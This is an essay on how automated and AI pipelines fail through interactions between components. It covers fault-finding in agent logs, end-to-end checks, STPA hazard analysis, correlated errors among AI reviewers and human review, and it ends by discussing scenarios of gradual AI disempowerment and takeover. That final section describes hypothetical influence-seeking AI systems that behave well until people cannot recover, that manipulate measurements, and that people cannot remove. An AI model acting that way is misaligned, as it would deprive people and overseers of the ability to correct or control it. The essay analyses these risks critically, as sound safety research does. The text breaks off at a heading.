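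In the railway test, the detector had the highest blame score for every disturbance reported. For fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for a signal classifier. These scores suggest checking the detector first, but they are hard to interpret because shares of blame should add up to 1 for each disturbance, and the published totals range from about 0.1 to just over 1.

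SETA did better in a sanity check on three image classifiers, estimating each one's accuracy to within two percentage points without using the correct labels. It ranked the wrong classifier last, but the two least accurate were almost tied.

SETA's main difficulty with interaction failures is that it counts a run as failed only when a component breaks its own rule. A tester could add a rule for the final output, and SETA would then detect that something was wrong, but it could not trace the problem to a component, because none deviated. SETA also compares a component with itself, so an answer that is wrong in the same way both times passes.

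### Finding the step in an agent's log

Agents leave long written logs, and researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive error in them. Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a log. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still get the agent right, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

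Newer methods follow information through the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each problem came from and what it affected. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved table was correct and listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent had left it out and included the eleventh film. DeFA therefore traced the error to step 16, as human experts had.

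A second benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses deliberately created failures to avoid doubtful labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers injected one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The table below gives results on both benchmarks, all obtained with the language model GLM-5.2. The Who&When Pro results cover 300 runs.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
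|---|---|---|
| Who&When, one simple prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, one simple prompt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA clearly improves on the simple prompt, but part of the gain on Who&When comes from distinguishing neighbouring steps. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, DeFA scores 71.7% and the simple prompt 68.5%. A developer who also reads a few steps before and after the given answer would therefore find the error about as often with the simple prompt as with DeFA.

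The benchmark affected accuracy more than the method did. The simple prompt found the right step almost four times as often when researchers had injected the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows one reason to distrust scores on injected errors. In one agent system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that always chose the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time.

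Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses models without this training, so this clue probably explains little of its score. But because the trained models' scores fell so far, a company should test a specially trained fault-finder on natural failures before trusting it.

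Even strong models do poorly at finding the first mistake in long runs that failed naturally. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on runs of up to 200 steps. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software repair and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers also trained a small model on human labels, and it did better than the large ones, including on scientific tasks it had not seen in training.

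In and colleagues argue that such low scores mostly reflect benchmarks that accept one answer when several are reasonable. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how well the models ranked the steps that the specialists had marked. The best model reached 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guesses. This supports their view that single-answer tests understate the models' ability, but 0.44 is still modest. Ambiguity also can't explain all of the failures in Rahman's study, where two people working independently usually agreed on the first mistake.

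These scores don't measure how well a model would trace a pure interaction failure. Every failed run in Who&When Pro contains a step that researchers made wrong on purpose, and Rahman and colleagues scored the models on runs in which people could mark a first mistake. A model that must always blame a step will pick one even when every step followed its instructions. A developer who then rewrites that step may leave the mismatch in place.

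## Automated checks that can stand in for the human one

An automated check can detect an interaction failure only by examining more than one component. The classic design for such a check comes from the "careful file transfer" that Saltzer and colleagues use to explain the end-to-end argument. A program has to copy a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damaging it, and half of the program runs on each computer. A's half reads the file and passes it to communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where other software unpacks them and B's half writes the file to disk.

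The paper lists five threats to the file. A's disk may return wrong data. The software on either computer may make a mistake while copying the data, and so may the processor or memory. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash partway through. A designer could protect each step separately, for example by doing everything three times, but that would be expensive and would require all the software to be free of errors, including the parts other people wrote.

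The alternative is a single check at the end. A stores a checksum with the original file. After the transfer, B's half of the program reads the new copy back from the disk, calculates its checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the program starts again. This check detects damage to the file whichever step caused it.

A perfect network would remove only one of the five threats, so the program would still need the final check. With that check in place, a better network only reduces how often the program has to start again. The same reasoning applies to duplicates. A network can delete a packet that it has accidentally copied, but if a program sends a request twice because it received no reply, the network treats them as two different messages. In the invented invoice pipeline, a mail server that never delivered a message twice would not have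 prevented the double payment, because the first step listed the invoice twice.

Saltzer and colleagues concede that checks along the way can save a great deal of time. In their example network, which loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete on 37% of attempts, but a file of 1,000 packets does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. If the network resends each lost packet, the larger file needs only about ten extra packets. These intermediate checks don't have to be perfect, because the final check catches what they miss.

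Moors points out in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that even the final check can miss a damaged file, since the checksum can match by chance. Most programs leave the check out anyway, because reading the file back doubles the disk work at the receiving end and errors inside a single computer are rare. Moors concludes that whether to include the check depends on how far the designer trusts the unchecked steps.

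### Checks that do not need the right answer

A checksum works because A still has the original file. Most pipelines have no original to check against. An agency that automates benefit decisions, for example, has no list of correct decisions to compare the output with, and if it had one, it would not need the pipeline. *Pramana* (2026), which is about verifying claims in networks of AI agents, points out that measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires right answers, and that a stronger judge brought in to supply them would need checking too.

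Designers therefore test for properties that every correct result must have, though some wrong results have them too. One such property is the form of the data. A typed handover specifies the type and unit of each field's value and rejects anything else. If the thruster file for Mars Climate Orbiter had included a unit with each number, the navigation software could have converted the figures. Such checks need few resources and raise few false alarms, and typed interfaces prevented most of the data mismatches in Paul and Nandy's test system.

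Type checks, including checks on units, can't detect a well-formed value that is wrong. The order for the boy at UCSF was in milligrams per kilogram, a normal unit for a child's dose. Robodebt divided dollars per year by fortnights per year and got dollars per fortnight, which is the correct unit. Tests that run two systems together can find mismatches that type checks miss, but someone also has to specify the correct result.

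### Reconciling totals

Reconciliation compares a pipeline's totals with totals from a source the pipeline did not produce. If the invented company compared its payments with its suppliers' monthly statements, it would find the duplicate. Comparing the payments with its payment orders would not reveal it, because the orders contain the same duplicate. The barcode scan at UCSF had the same weakness, because it checked the medication against an order that already contained the error.

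In early 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb mistakenly gave out 620,000 bitcoins, and it later paid customers about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). Crediting an account does not create coins, so comparing customers' balances with the coins the exchange holds would expose an error like this. A later inspection found that three exchanges made this comparison only once a day (Chae, 2026, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*). The regulator plans to make every exchange do it automatically every five minutes.

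An error at a random moment would then go unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average instead of 12 hours. A customer may still have time to sell or withdraw the coins, so the comparison would work better if a mismatch also froze the accounts.

Totals can also agree when the details are wrong. Two errors may cancel out, or the right amount may go to the wrong supplier. In Robodebt, the averaged fortnightly incomes added up to the annual figure from the tax office, so reconciling the two would not have revealed the false debts. Comparing the averages with payslips would have exposed the error, because payslips show when people earned the money.

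### Limits on size and speed

People used to delay pipelines just by working slowly, and designers can restore some of that delay with limits. A 2020 article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes a program that adds computers to a group when their processors are more than 60% busy. The program never lets the group shrink below three computers, so even a completely wrong measurement cannot switch everything off. It also waits 120 seconds after each change before making another, which gives the change time to show up in the measurements and makes the program less likely to overreact.

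A speed limit reduces harm only if detection depends on elapsed time rather than the number of cases handled. In the earlier example of a pipeline that only complaints could expose, the first complaint came after about 20 people had been harmed, and handling ten times as many cases a day would not change that number. The limit helps after the complaint, while the company investigates. If the investigation takes five days, a pipeline with 200 cases a day and a 1% error rate harms ten more people, and one with 2,000 cases a day harms 100.

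Size limits work best against extreme errors. A rule that no order may exceed ten times the usual dose would have stopped the 39 pills at UCSF, if nobody could dismiss it with a click. It would not stop a dose that was 30% too high. Tighter limits catch more errors but also block more legitimate orders, such as an unusual dose that a seriously ill patient needs.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over the rest. If the version gets one case in 1,000 wrong, a first stage of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases. Somebody also has to recognise the error. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, list what an engineer considers when deciding whether to return to the previous version: errors in the service's responses, the release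 timeline and customer complaints. A wrong answer in a valid format would appear only in the complaints, which may arrive after the next stage has begun.

Some failures don't appear in a small trial. A program that sold 75 contracts would not have disturbed the market in 2010, and a retry loop may start only when a system is close to its capacity. Staged release can also create a mismatch, because the old and new versions run side by side and may exchange data. Returning to the old version has the same problem, and slides from a STAMP Workshop (2026) consider the case where part of a service is still running the faulty version.

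### Looking for unsafe actions in advance

All these checks operate while a pipeline is running. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on Leveson's theory of accidents, is meant to find interaction failures on paper, preferably before anyone builds the system. The method's handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), gives an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries carried the parked cars across the water, every device worked as designed and disabled its car, so nobody could drive the cars off. The whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

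STPA has four steps. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each instruction and what information comes back. Next they identify when each instruction would be unsafe, and finally they look for what could cause those unsafe instructions.

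Google's reliability engineers have described applying the method to a small pipeline much like the one behind the company's December 2020 outage. Data collectors measure how much computing capacity each service uses, and other software combines the measurements into one figure per service. A program called the rightsizer reduces a service's quota if this figure is consistently below it. The loss to prevent is an outage, and the hazard is a service whose quota is too small. The table applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe instruction to "reduce this service's quota". Google's engineers analyse the second kind, and the other entries are illustrations.

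| How the instruction is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Unused capacity stays reserved while another service runs short |
| The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances or amount | The new quota is below what the service needs |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The cut takes effect just before a seasonal rise in demand |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable to a single cut |

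The engineers reverse the second entry to get a requirement that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. They then consider four ways this requirement could be violated. The rightsizer may calculate badly, or it may receive wrong information or none. The quota system may fail to receive an instruction, or it may carry one out incorrectly.

The engineers quickly focused on the usage figure, which depended on several collectors and some complicated rules for combining their data. If the figure was too low, the rightsizer would work exactly as designed and cut the quota too far. People had paid much more attention to the rightsizer's formula than to the data it received.

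This happened to a critical service in 2021. Google held each reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but the system never told anyone that a reduction was pending. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and a significant outage followed. A diagram of the control loop would have shown a delay meant for people but no information going to them. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* recommends detecting such an unsafe state and correcting it automatically, or at least alerting the people involved.

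Google's engineers report that STPA has uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused outages, and that each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' time. They don't report how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. These results are encouraging, but Leveson developed the theory behind the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops for details.

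The handbook also says that the four kinds of unsafe instruction are provably complete, so analysts who use all four won't overlook a whole category. They still have to think of the circumstances that would make an instruction unsafe. Someone analysing the ferries would have had to know that rental cars had anti-theft devices. The number of combinations can also become large. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most advanced AI systems, found several unsafe circumstances for every instruction it examined.

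### AI reviewers and correlated errors

Many developers now have a second language model check the first one's output, because a model can judge results that nobody could write a rule for. This helps less if the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

Suppose both models answer the same yes-or-no question about each case, and each is wrong with probability p. If only one is wrong, they disagree and somebody can investigate. If both are wrong, they agree and the error stays hidden. With independent errors this happens with probability p × p. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models are always wrong together, the probability is

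hidden errors = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two models' errors, which equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). To get the share of the first model's errors that the second exposes, divide the hidden errors by p and subtract the result from 1:

share exposed = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the check, whatever the error rate. In the table, each model is wrong in 10% of cases.

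| Correlation | Cases with a hidden error | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a more general formula for models with different error rates. For example, if one model is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, errors would stay hidden in 0.5% of cases if the models' errors were independent, but could stay hidden in up to 5% if they were correlated.

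Measurements show that the correlation between different models' errors is well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored higher than they should have, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

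Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

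With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, a panel of any size could never count for more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as right, even though some of the questions divide people, so the correlation may be lower on questions with clearer answers.

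Models can also make the same mistakes on questions with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models it tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote could have produced the right answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models.

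*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared three leading models from different companies as checkers of AI agents' work, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the error rates. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both models made, two independent models that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. The study does show that the models differ in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

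Choosing a checker from a different company therefore helps less than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models, reading their judgements from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 on average, compared with 0.36), but the different-family pairs accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8%). When the researchers read the activity another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The formula suggests why accuracy matters more. At a correlation of 0.25, halving both error rates from 10% to 5% reduces hidden errors from 3.3% to 1.4% of cases. Without better accuracy, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.05 to achieve the same reduction.

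*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written code and text containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths of the errors undetected. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original. Incomplete records of some same-model reviews also make the comparison less certain.

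Gorbett and colleagues can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, because a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent. The test would also miss errors in a pipeline that consistently applied a wrong rule.

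### False alarms and failures that checks add

Because most results are right, even a fairly good check can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a pipeline handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer program that flags 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones would raise 16 true alarms and 99 false ones. If the pipeline automatically rejected everything flagged, it would block 99 correct results to stop 16 errors. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than nine hours a day. Since about six alarms in seven would be false, that person might learn to ignore them, as UCSF's physicians did. If the program flagged only 1% of the right results, it would raise about 36 alarms a day, nearly half of them true.

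Running the same reviewer repeatedly can make the problem worse. Song reports that in an earlier experiment of his, a second round of review by the same model raised false alarms by 62% without finding more of the real errors.

A check is another component with its own assumptions. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software prevented pilots from using the engines' reverse thrust in the air, where it is dangerous. The software recognised a landing partly by the weight on the wheels and how fast they were turning. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots knew they were on the ground, but the check, working as designed, prevented them from using reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

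Automated hazard analysis can introduce hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out STPA. The dangers it identifies include a tool that emails its report while validation errors are still unresolved, and rules for the AI that change between runs. It is worth asking what happens when any automatic check is wrong, late or missing. If the pipeline stops, the check may cause an outage like the one at NATS. If the pipeline continues, someone needs to know that its output is not being properly checked.

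### When human approval works

A company can also keep a person in the pipeline or bring one back. Human approval is expensive, and it catches errors only if the reviewer does more than sign off. The article by Google's engineers quotes the early systems theorist W. Ross Ashby's four conditions for controlling any process, which also apply to a human reviewer. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of how it works and a way to observe its state. Reviewers therefore need enough time, independent information and the authority to stop a result.

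Google's delay provided only time. The nurse at UCSF had no independent information and did not feel able to stop. Many people who received Robodebt notices had the information but no authority to cancel the debts.

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. At five minutes a case, a reviewer who works seven hours a day can examine 84 cases, so reviewing all 2,000 would take 24 people. Two reviewers would have about 25 seconds per case. They could probably notice a payment with three extra zeros in that time, but could not call a supplier.

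Independent information has to come from outside the pipeline, for example from the original documents or the person affected. Forming their own view before they see the pipeline's answer, at least on a sample of cases, also helps reviewers avoid being influenced by it. A company can test whether its reviewers are checking by occasionally inserting a known error and intercepting it afterwards. AI can help by finding documents or suggesting questions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of two models on scientific manuscripts, concludes that they may be useful for generating comments under human oversight but not for scoring or screening.

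Authority means that a reviewer can stop a result without persuading a manager and without a penalty if the result turns out to be right. Leveson and Thomas note that letting several operators stop a process directly can make the response faster, but each may assume that another will act. So one named person needs to be responsible, as in the agent teams with a safety lead. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend sending every action with outside effects through a separate control that the agent cannot disable. As the risk rises, the control can go from recording the action to pausing it, asking a person to confirm it, or blocking it.

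This lets a company reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo. The company with the invoice pipeline might require approval for the first payment to a new supplier and for any change of bank account. It could pay routine invoices automatically and reconcile them with the suppliers' statements, because a supplier it knows well will usually return a duplicate payment.

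## The argument that whole economies could fail this way

A company that pays for careful human reviewers has higher costs than a rival without them. Some AI safety researchers argue that such competition could spread the failures of single pipelines to companies, governments and eventually whole economies, until people could no longer correct the result. Nobody has observed a failure on that scale, so these arguments are forecasts and depend heavily on their premises.

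### Measurable goals and sudden breakdown

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In both, developers have not solved intent alignment, meaning they cannot build AI systems that really try to do what their operators want.

The slow failure comes from pursuing whatever people can measure. Trial and error can find ways to make Bob vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't find ways to help him work out whether he should, because nobody can measure that. Machine learning widens this gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals by testing far more strategies than people could. A police force that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security may begin by preventing crime, then start suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. A company that aims for profit may end up manipulating its customers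 and regulators.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for people, who will then hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable goal. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and experts honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may be no moment when everyone recognises that society has lost control.

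The sudden failure involves systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because performing well would gain it influence. Christiano does not know how common such systems would be. They would make themselves useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupted the automated systems that society relied on. As some systems failed, others would face conditions unlike those in their training and fail as well. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep behaving well.

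Such a breakdown can start without any influence-seeking. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns in *Scaling sameness* that one unusual input can make many similar agents fail at once while appearing to confirm one another, as Kohli's AI judges sometimes did. If the systems do seek influence, Christiano says, the main difference from a normal accident is that people would afterwards be left with powerful systems they probably could not remove.

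### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells several versions of one story. In the first, software becomes able to manage a company's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies deal with one another faster than with anyone else, and together they eventually cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Critch calls them the "production web" because they can eventually operate without any outside company.

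Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become cheap and plentiful. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

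In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, as an example of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since it will get there even if someone wanders off or a different person leads. In the production web, competition keeps replacing slow producers with fast ones, so correcting a single company or AI system may not change the outcome. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

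Keeping people involved does not necessarily help either. Critch imagines two countries, each threatening to destroy the other if its own detection system reports an attack. A false report would start a war whether the system retaliates automatically or people follow public orders to retaliate.

The production web story depends on how much growth a company loses by taking people into account. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold (10,000^0.95) and remains a serious competitor. But if waiting for human decisions halves the second company's growth rate, it grows only 100-fold (10,000^0.5) and ends up a hundredth of its rival's size. On these invented figures, competition threatens human control much more than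 it threatens spending on human welfare.

It is also debatable whether each company's software is locally correct. Critch writes that the software's true objectives are opaque numbers, tuned to produce profitable business practices. The software works if its specification is to raise output, but fails if its specification is to do what the board would want on reflection. In the second case, better software might prevent the disaster. The same ambiguity made it hard to say whether the program at the English chemical reactor had failed.

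### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a pure interaction failure. It argues that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Companies supply what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.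 Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do.

If AI systems replace people in these roles, Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and its automated police do not hesitate to follow orders. In the milder outcome, people become richer but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

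Fixing a problem in one area can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but it makes citizens depend on the state for their living just as the state is coming to depend less on them.

The table compares the main premises of the three arguments with cases from real pipelines.

| Premise | Closest real case | What the argument adds |
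|---|---|---|
| Christiano: systems pursue a measurable substitute for the real goal | A distance model improved on its own test and made car detection worse | Systems also learn to manipulate the measurement |
| Christiano: many systems fail together | Two identical flight-plan programs stopped on the same input | Some systems take advantage, so nobody can recover |
| Critch: each step makes sense to whoever takes it | Two booksellers' pricing rules pushed a book above $23 million | Nobody can reset the process |
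| Critch: automation outruns oversight | Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week | The companies no longer need people at all |
| Kulveit: people provide checks that no design lists | An employee asks about late figures before sending a report | People also have bargaining power |
| Kulveit: a failure in one system weakens others | AWS's automatic repairs delayed its recovery | People's own preferences change |

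An employee who catches an error supplies information, which a good enough program might also supply. But no automated check can replace the bargaining power of workers who can strike or soldiers who can refuse to fire, because they can create problems for anyone who ignores them.

AI-generated news, entertainment and companionship could change what people want, and with it the standard by which they judge the outcome. This problem also has no counterpart in an ordinary pipeline. An engineer can check payments against invoices because the payment program can't change whether the company objects to paying twice.

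Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence on bargaining power. These states live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, repeats the comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. Norway doesn't fit any simple rule, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a great deal, which supports the proposal's advice to pass such taxes while governments still need their citizens.

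### Customers, courts and voters

Whatever happens inside companies, customers can stop buying, victims can sue and voters can remove a government. These end-to-end checks have worked before, though slowly. MiDAS and Robodebt both continued for more than a year after judges or newspapers had raised the alarm. The governments of Michigan and Australia still depended on their citizens' taxes and votes.

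Critch replies that these checks may miss a real problem. Customers of the production web are delighted with its prices, and it passes competition law's test of whether consumers are worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a boycott has little effect if consumers account for only a small share of spending.

Better law could help. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, discusses the "A-corp", a corporation in which an AI can act on behalf of a human owner. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment, and replies that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway. But someone must enforce the law. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if laws still bind AI after people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. People's safety then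 depends on whether that enforcer is aligned.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, strike and pass laws, and a model that leaves this out will show society sliding towards disaster. The criticism is serious because whether a disturbance grows depends on everything in the loop, including resistance. But it is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and regulation and expect economic and political pressure to overcome them. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict.

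### Owners who want their money's worth

Companies lose money when automation goes wrong, so one would expect their owners to fix it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) objects more broadly that even if human labour becomes worthless, people will still own the capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. All income goes to human owners if AIs earn no wages, and governments can tax any wages AIs do earn. Human buyers would also keep some control over culture, because people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing.

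Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. His notes are rough, written after a couple of days' thought, but he identifies a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why most people might lose influence, but they are much less convincing about why the heads of governments and AI companies would lose it too.

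One reply is that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. However, British kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, so the example hardly shows that rulers lose control without noticing. A stronger reply is that ownership becomes more fragile when wages disappear. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. In an economy that doesn't need workers, people would have no wages to fall back on, so they would depend entirely on the state to protect their property.

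Owners may also find that intervening would do too much damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the technical means to switch a system off but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. It suggests independent fallback systems, tested procedures for switching to them, and staff who keep their expertise. These remedies would also suit a single pipeline.

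Owners also correct only the failures that hurt them. The two booksellers had good reason to fix an absurd price, but a company may lose nothing when its automation harms people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

### AI systems that protect people

Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and Davidson thinks the few leading countries and companies could then agree to prevent it. He adds that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent. Because the process is gradual, people could also study problems as they appeared and use AI to solve them. Silent failures weaken this last point, because people can't respond early to problems they can't see.

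The main dispute is whether good advice to each person produces a good result for everyone. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve collective problems, but is not certain. The answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement or rush to make binding threats before their rivals do.

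Paliskara's small simulations with shared resources offer a little evidence that serving each user does not automatically serve the group, and that rules for working together can help. None of them tested whether agents could persuade governments to cooperate.

People might also choose advisers that tell them what they want to hear. In the strongest version of the argument Davidson could construct, companies sell increasingly flattering AIs, and customers dismiss warnings from more truthful ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes how individual use could affect the wider economy. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values before any AI competed with people directly.

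### Signs of lost influence

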